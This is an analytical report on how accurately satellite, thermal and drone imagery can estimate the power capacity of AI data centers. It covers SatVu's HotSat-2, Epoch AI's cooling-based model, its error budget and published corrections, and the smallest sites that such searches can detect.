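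HotSat-2 records mid-wave infrared light (SatVu, 2026). At a typical mid-wave wavelength of 4 micrometers, a surface at 40 °C emits about 46% more light than the same surface at 30 °C, so a working coil should stand out from an idle one. But that wavelength is about seven times that of green light, so a telescope of a given size blurs it about seven times as much. This is one reason thermal images are coarser than ordinary ones.

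The advertised resolution is 3.5 m. If that is the pixel size, neighboring chillers would blend as they do in PlanetScope images. A row of twenty would appear as one warm strip, and ten chillers at full load would look much like twenty at half load. Each fan on a large cooling tower would cover about one and a half pixels, so a lone tower might appear as a warm spot, but towers in a block would merge. Large transformers several meters apart are more likely to give separate readings.

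#### SatVu's claims

SatVu is more optimistic. *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises images that show which substations and cooling units are active. The company says a site's opening is "often visible days or weeks before public announcements". It sells this as a service for investors and gives no test results or error rates.

SatVu's main example is a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company's press release, *SatVu releases first-of-its-kind thermal image revealing true operational activity* (Satellite Evolution, 2025), says the image distinguishes active from dormant parts of the site in near real time. But SatVu released the image in December 2025, before HotSat-2 was in orbit. The company's only earlier satellite worked from June to December 2023, according to eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu*. If that satellite took the image, the image was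 about two years old when SatVu released it. The press release also doesn't compare the warm areas with the mine's operating records.

SatVu also promises oversight at all hours "regardless of weather". A single satellite can't watch a site continuously, and thick cloud blocks mid-wave infrared light as well as visible light. More satellites would reduce the gaps in coverage. Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* (2026) reports plans for a fleet of ten, with up to 20 chances a day to image a site.

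#### Sun on the roof

Sunlight can also make idle equipment look warm. HotSat-2 crosses the equator northbound at noon, according to the World Meteorological Organization's record *HOTSAT-2*, so its daytime images show surfaces that have been in the sun all morning.

Sunlight can make it hard to tell running equipment from idle equipment, even in thermal images from a low-flying drone. SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026) describes a drone flight over Microsoft's Wisconsin campus near midday on August 20, when the sun had warmed the concrete and the idle equipment, reducing the contrast. SynMax looked for details that sunlight wouldn't explain, such as warm coils beside cooler fan hubs and differences between sections of the same cooling array, and concluded that the array was running at partial load. Many of those details are smaller than a HotSat-2 pixel.

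The neighboring hall, MKE03, showed no strong heat signal, although Microsoft had announced in June that the whole facility was operational. SynMax attributes this to cooling units on the sides of the hall, which expose little warm surface to an overhead camera. An analyst with only the thermal image could have concluded that the hall was idle.

Epoch AI also uses drone video and thermal images to judge whether some sites are operating. Video shows directly whether a fan is turning, but a drone has to fly near the site, which may be impossible in another country.

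HotSat-2 also passes over the night side of the Earth at about midnight, when the sun is no longer heating the roofs. The best use of thermal images may be to compare two cloud-free night images of the same cooling yard, taken in similar weather before and after the building opened. If the chiller row became much warmer and nearby roofs did not, that would be good evidence that the chillers had started.

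## How accurate are the counts, and when do they fail?

If a large site is already known and its cooling equipment is in the open, an analyst can probably count the cooling units to within a few percent. An estimate of the site's power can easily be off by a third. Most of the extra error comes from converting the count into megawatts, so sharper images do little to reduce it.

A count can go wrong in four ways, with very different consequences.

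| Error | Example | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Missed or double-counted machines | One of seven cooling towers missed at a Google building in Omaha | 14% too low |
| Mismeasured fans | One pixel of error on a 5.5 m fan | About 11% at 30 cm, 18% at 50 cm |
| Wrong type of equipment | Air-cooled condensers taken for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site | Probably five to seven times too high |
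| Equipment not visible from above | Amazon's standard buildings | The whole building's cooling is missing |

### Missed and double-counted machines

Missing one machine matters less when a site has many. Colossus 2 had 121 chillers in September 2025, so missing one would lower the count by 0.8%. Random mistakes also partly cancel, as in the Utah car counts, where the totals were off by no more than 4%.

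Mistakes that affect a whole row don't cancel out. If a building has four equal rows of chillers, overlooking a row behind the hall makes the total 25% too low, while counting one row twice when combining two images makes it 25% too high. Marking every machine on a single site plan prevents the double count.

### Mismeasured fans

Epoch AI estimates a cooling tower's capacity from the number and diameter of its fans. If capacity is proportional to fan area, which grows with the square of the diameter, a small percentage error in the diameter causes roughly twice that error in capacity. A 5.5 m fan spans about 18 pixels at 30 cm per pixel and 11 at 50 cm. A one-pixel error therefore changes the measured diameter by about 5.5% at 30 cm or 9% at 50 cm, and the estimated capacity by about 11% or 18%.

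The Omaha building has 14 of these fans. If the errors are random, averaging all 14 measurements reduces the shift to about 3% at 30 cm and 5% at 50 cm. But blur can make every fan look a pixel too wide, and averaging doesn't remove that error. An analyst can check for it by measuring something of known length in the same image, such as a 12.2 m shipping container.

Chiller fans are too small to measure this way. A 0.95 m fan is about three pixels across at 30 cm resolution, so an error of one pixel would change its area by more than half. Analysts count these fans instead. If an analyst counts 22 fans on a 24-fan chiller, the estimate is 8% too low, and applying that count to a row of identical chillers makes the total 8% too low.

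### The wrong type of equipment

Misidentifying a machine can cause a far larger error. When Epoch AI mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers, its model estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Comparing the Omaha towers with Trane's chillers shows roughly how large the mistake was. By Epoch AI's estimate, the towers remove about 0.63 MW of heat per square meter of fan. Trane's 22-fan chillers provide 0.09 to 0.12 MW of cooling per square meter, about one-fifth to one-seventh as much. If Fairwater's condensers perform roughly like those chillers, the building's cooling capacity would be about 200 to 300 MW instead of 1.5 GW.

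Epoch AI noticed the error because the result was absurd. Abilene's Building 3 has 103 MW of IT power on 45,000 square meters of floor, so at the same density 1.5 GW would need about 650,000 square meters. Any analyst can quickly check an estimate by dividing it by the floor area. This check wouldn't catch a smaller error, such as mistaking dry coolers for chillers, because both estimates would look plausible.

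### Equipment not visible from above

Epoch AI's model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, and an analyst who relied only on visible fans would record these buildings as having no capacity. If one held 30,000 Trainium chips that use 500 W each, the chips would draw 15 MW. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the servers and other IT equipment, which would bring IT power to about 26 MW.

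Analysts can still recognize these buildings, though estimating their capacity is difficult. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of the county and found buildings that matched an Amazon site it already knew in Indiana.

Backup generators offer another way to estimate a data center's peak power. Air-quality permits often list their number and capacity. Owners often install enough backup capacity to run the whole data center at its peak, but sometimes they install much less. Epoch AI finds this increasingly common at the largest AI sites, so an estimate based on generators there could be far too low.

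### From machines to megawatts

Even a perfect count has to pass through a model. Epoch AI built its model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It multiplies the number of cooling units by the estimated capacity of each, then divides by a "cooling overhead" to get IT power:

IT power = number of units × capacity per unit / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for the heat that power supplies, lights and other equipment also give off. It lies between 1 and the site's peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Epoch AI usually assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

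The table gives a rough error budget for a yard of air-cooled chillers, assuming a peak PUE of 1.4. The chiller figure comes from Trane's 22-fan machines, whose capacities range 18% either side of the middle. If the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Source of error | Assumed size |
|---|---|
| Number of chillers | 4% |
| Fans per chiller, off by one pair in 24 | 8% |
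| Capacity of a chiller whose fans are counted correctly | 18% |
| Cooling overhead, 1.2 give or take 0.2 | 17% |
| Combined | 26% |

Even with a perfect count, the combined error would still be 25%, so a buyer who pays for a sharper image to improve the count gains very little. Identifying the chillers' manufacturer would be more useful, because its data sheet could remove much of the 18% error.

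The budget does not account for spare machines. If a quarter of the chillers are spares that the owner does not expect to need even at full load, the calculation overstates IT power by a third, however good the image is.

### The Omaha permit

The best match between a count and an official document is for the Google building in Omaha. Epoch AI's model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from seven towers with two 5.5 m fans each. A permit lists the towers' nominal water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to 211.7 MW, a difference of 0.6%.

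However, the permit gives a flow of water, not an amount of heat. Epoch AI converted flow to heat using an industry convention of 15,000 BTU per hour for every three gallons per minute, which assumes that the towers cool the water by 10 °F (5.6 °C). If they cooled the same flow by 8 °C, they would remove about 305 MW. The match is good evidence that Epoch AI counted the towers correctly and that its model reproduces their nominal rating, but weaker evidence of how much heat they can remove on a given day.

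The match is also weak evidence of how much power the computers inside use. Epoch AI's current entry for the site lists 79 MW of IT power per building, less than two-fifths of the 210.5 MW cooling capacity. Dividing that capacity by an overhead of 1.2 would have given 175 MW. The entry doesn't explain the gap. Google may have installed spare towers, sized them for very hot weather or left room for chips that use more power. The 79 MW figure is also an estimate and could be wrong.

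### Epoch AI's validation

Epoch AI compared its cooling model's estimates with the true cooling capacity in the two cases where it obtained that figure, and they were nearly perfect. For other sites, it compared them with a reference value, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, and they fell between 77% and 118% of that value.

That range makes the model look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI tuned it partly on the same reference data. The largest error was higher before the tuning, and a model adjusted to fit one set of sites will usually do worse on others. Some of the reference figures are also estimates that depend on assumptions about how much power a server uses beyond its AI chips. A fairer test would be to publish estimates for new sites, leave them unchanged and compare them with any figures that owners or regulators later release.

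Epoch AI's additional analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value. This is the better figure to use for a new site. It is also consistent with the error budget above, since a typical error of 26% implies that about 80% of estimates should be within a third of the actual value.

For a site estimated at 100 MW, a factor of 1.4 means a range of 71 to 140 MW, and one site in five would fall outside it. If an agreement limited sites to 100 MW, and errors in both directions were equally likely, an analyst would need an estimate of at least 140 MW to be about 90% confident that a site was over the limit.

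Larger errors are possible. According to the specifications Epoch AI collected, actual cooling capacity can range from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on operating conditions. Epoch AI hasn't seen an error that large in practice, although the unexplained gap at Omaha shows how much cooling capacity and IT power can differ.

Combining several kinds of evidence helps make estimates more accurate. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's total power, from sources including direct reports, its cooling model and its chip model. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. When it launched its database, Epoch AI said that images, permits and hardware specifications together could give capacity within "surprisingly narrow margins", which is a fair description of the Abilene estimates. Epoch AI is more cautious about images alone, and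 its methodology refers to "wide error bars".

### Corrections after publication

A capacity estimate can be wrong even when the buildings are counted correctly, because they may start operating later than assumed. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes such an error at Abilene in April 2026. Epoch AI had estimated that the site reached 600 MW on April 1, but a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW was operational as of April 22. For about three weeks, the estimate had been triple the capacity implied by Oracle's post. Epoch AI then moved the 600 MW date to late May.

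Another correction concerned what the buildings were used for. Epoch AI had included five of Meta's ordinary data centers and a tent building in its entry for Prometheus, an AI site in Ohio. It removed them after an industry expert familiar with the project explained that the ordinary data centers weren't the ones Meta had refitted. An analyst could have counted every machine around those buildings correctly and still overstated the size of the AI site.

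More routine revisions are smaller. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists one from November 6, 2026, that lowered the estimated power of Huawei's Horinger campus from 184 to 170 MW, or by about 8%. Small revisions like this don't prove that an estimate is accurate, because a new estimate from the same model can repeat the old one's mistakes. The Oracle post was more informative because it came from an outside source.

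### How small a site can analysts find?

Finding an unknown site is harder than examining a known one, and small sites are much harder to find than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the practical lower limit at about 10 MW for sites that nobody is trying to hide, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Their figure is based solely on *Data Center Classifier*, which the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

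The test doesn't locate the limit precisely. The largest site it missed was 3.2 MW and the smallest it found was above 10 MW, so the limit could just as well be 4 MW. Four small sites are also too few to show that the classifier always misses small ones, because a classifier that finds half of them would still miss all four about 6% of the time.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of sites above 10 MW, so it's unclear how strongly a perfect score supports a low miss rate. Using a 95% confidence limit, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26% if there were ten sites, or up to about 10% if there were 30. They acknowledge that the test shows detection is possible at 10 MW but doesn't establish the smallest detectable site.

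They also don't report how often the classifier mislabeled other buildings as data centers. For a wide search, that rate matters as much as the number of misses. Suppose software scans a million large buildings, of which 1,000 are data centers above 10 MW. If it finds every data center but wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings, it will produce about 10,000 false alarms, and only about one in 11 flagged buildings will be a data center.

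#### Why small sites look ordinary

The main difficulty is identifying a building as a data center. The smallest chiller in Trane's catalog is 5.9 m long, or about 20 pixels at 30 cm resolution, so an analyst can easily detect it, but many other buildings also have chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the signs that distinguish a data center disappear as the site gets smaller.

| Site power | Typical cooling | How common it is elsewhere |
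|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, and 43% of larger ones |
| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 3% of US commercial buildings have central chillers, but these contain 19% of commercial floor space |
| 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar packaged air conditioning |

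A 10 MW data center can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and a block of cooling towers would be very unusual for a building that size. At 1 MW, the chillers could belong to a hospital, hotel or supermarket. At 0.1 MW, the whole data center fits in a 12 m container.

This account relies too heavily on cooling towers. Abilene has 824 MW of IT power and uses air-cooled chillers, so a 10 MW site could use them too. It would need about six to eight of Trane's 22-fan machines. The amount of cooling relative to the building's size is a better sign. An ordinary office needs very roughly 0.1 kW of cooling per square meter, so a 2,000 square meter office would need about 0.2 MW, a fiftieth of what the 10 MW data center needs. Eight large chillers beside a building that small would stand out even without a cooling tower.

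That sign is also weaker at smaller sites, particularly when the computers share a building with something else. A 10,000 square meter office might already need 1 MW of cooling. If its owner added a 1 MW computer room, the building might have two chillers instead of one, which wouldn't look unusual in an image. A sharper image wouldn't help much. Koopmanschap and Barten reach the same conclusion about aircraft and drones, which show more detail but still only the outside of the building.

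The limit in megawatts also corresponds to more computing each year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that AI chips' performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site built three years after another could do about four times as much computing while looking the same from above.

#### Searching a county and searching the world

The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images best suited to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, well above the 10 MW figure. It doubts that analysts can reliably find even those sites from scratch, since their buildings may look too generic. This is consistent with Clymer's result, because recognizing a data center in a prepared sample is much easier than picking one out from all the warehouses and factories in a country.

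Epoch AI's discoveries fall between the two. It found the Amazon buildings in Mississippi after a news report had narrowed the search to one county. It came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in New Albany, Ohio, while looking for a Meta site in a business park there. These finds show that visual searches can work in a small area, but they don't give a success rate for a whole country. Epoch AI also acknowledges that sites under 100 MW, many of which are missing from its database, could add up to a significant amount of computing.

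A known site has no comparable lower limit. If a permit gives the address of a 1 MW data center, an analyst can count its one or two chillers, but the estimate will be coarse because missing one machine could halve it.

### What Heim and Pilz doubted

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing power behind AI, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking how that computing power spreads. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, it is difficult to work out a data center's power consumption, or the number and type of its chips, from an image. In 2026, the Federation agreed that images can't show the chips, but replied that they can verify visible equipment and construction progress and support broad estimates of capacity.

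Heim and Pilz are right about the type of chip. Epoch AI usually infers it from which chips a company owned about three months before the building opened. That inference can be reasonable, but it doesn't come from the image, and it greatly affects the estimate of computing power. Epoch AI gives every building at Omaha 79 MW of IT power, but it estimates that Building 1 has the computing power of 40,000 H100s and Building 3 that of 111,000, because Building 3 opened two years later with newer chips. It projects about 401,000 for Building 5, planned for 2028. If all three have similar cooling, they could look alike from above and differ tenfold in computing power.

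Similarly, when Epoch AI revised its projections for the Horinger campus, it raised power from 346 to 351 MW but cut computing power by 16% because it now expected a different mix of chips.

Doubt about the number of chips is also justified if the analyst has only an image. But an analyst with an estimate of IT power and a good guess at the type of chip can calculate the number by division. Using Epoch AI's factor of 1.74, a 79 MW building could run about 65,000 chips of 700 W each or 45,000 chips of 1,000 W. Uncertainty about the building's power widens this range.

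Satellite images can't show how much electricity a data center is using, since even the speed of its fans is unknown, but they can often show how much it was built to use. The Federation points to Colossus, where Epoch AI's estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 MW and the published capacity was 300 MW. This supports the Federation's claim that "broad" estimates are possible, but it isn't a demanding test, because the top of the range is two and a half times the bottom and the utility had announced the 300 MW months before Epoch AI's database appeared.

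The Federation has stronger evidence for its claim about visible equipment. Outsiders could use the turbine counts at Colossus and the images of unfinished foundations at Ajman to check companies' statements without modeling power or chips. Heim and Pilz also made their argument about a year before Epoch AI released its database in November 2025, so they had far less published evidence. Their doubts about capacity now look too strong for big sites with visible cooling, but still hold for Amazon's standard buildings.

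Their wider conclusion about tracking the spread of computing power holds up better, because that power doesn't have to be in big sites. Scher and Thiergart describe a training run that uses 100,000 H100s in 20 data centers of 5,000 chips each. Each data center would need about 6 MW, and Clymer's classifier had no data centers of that size to detect.
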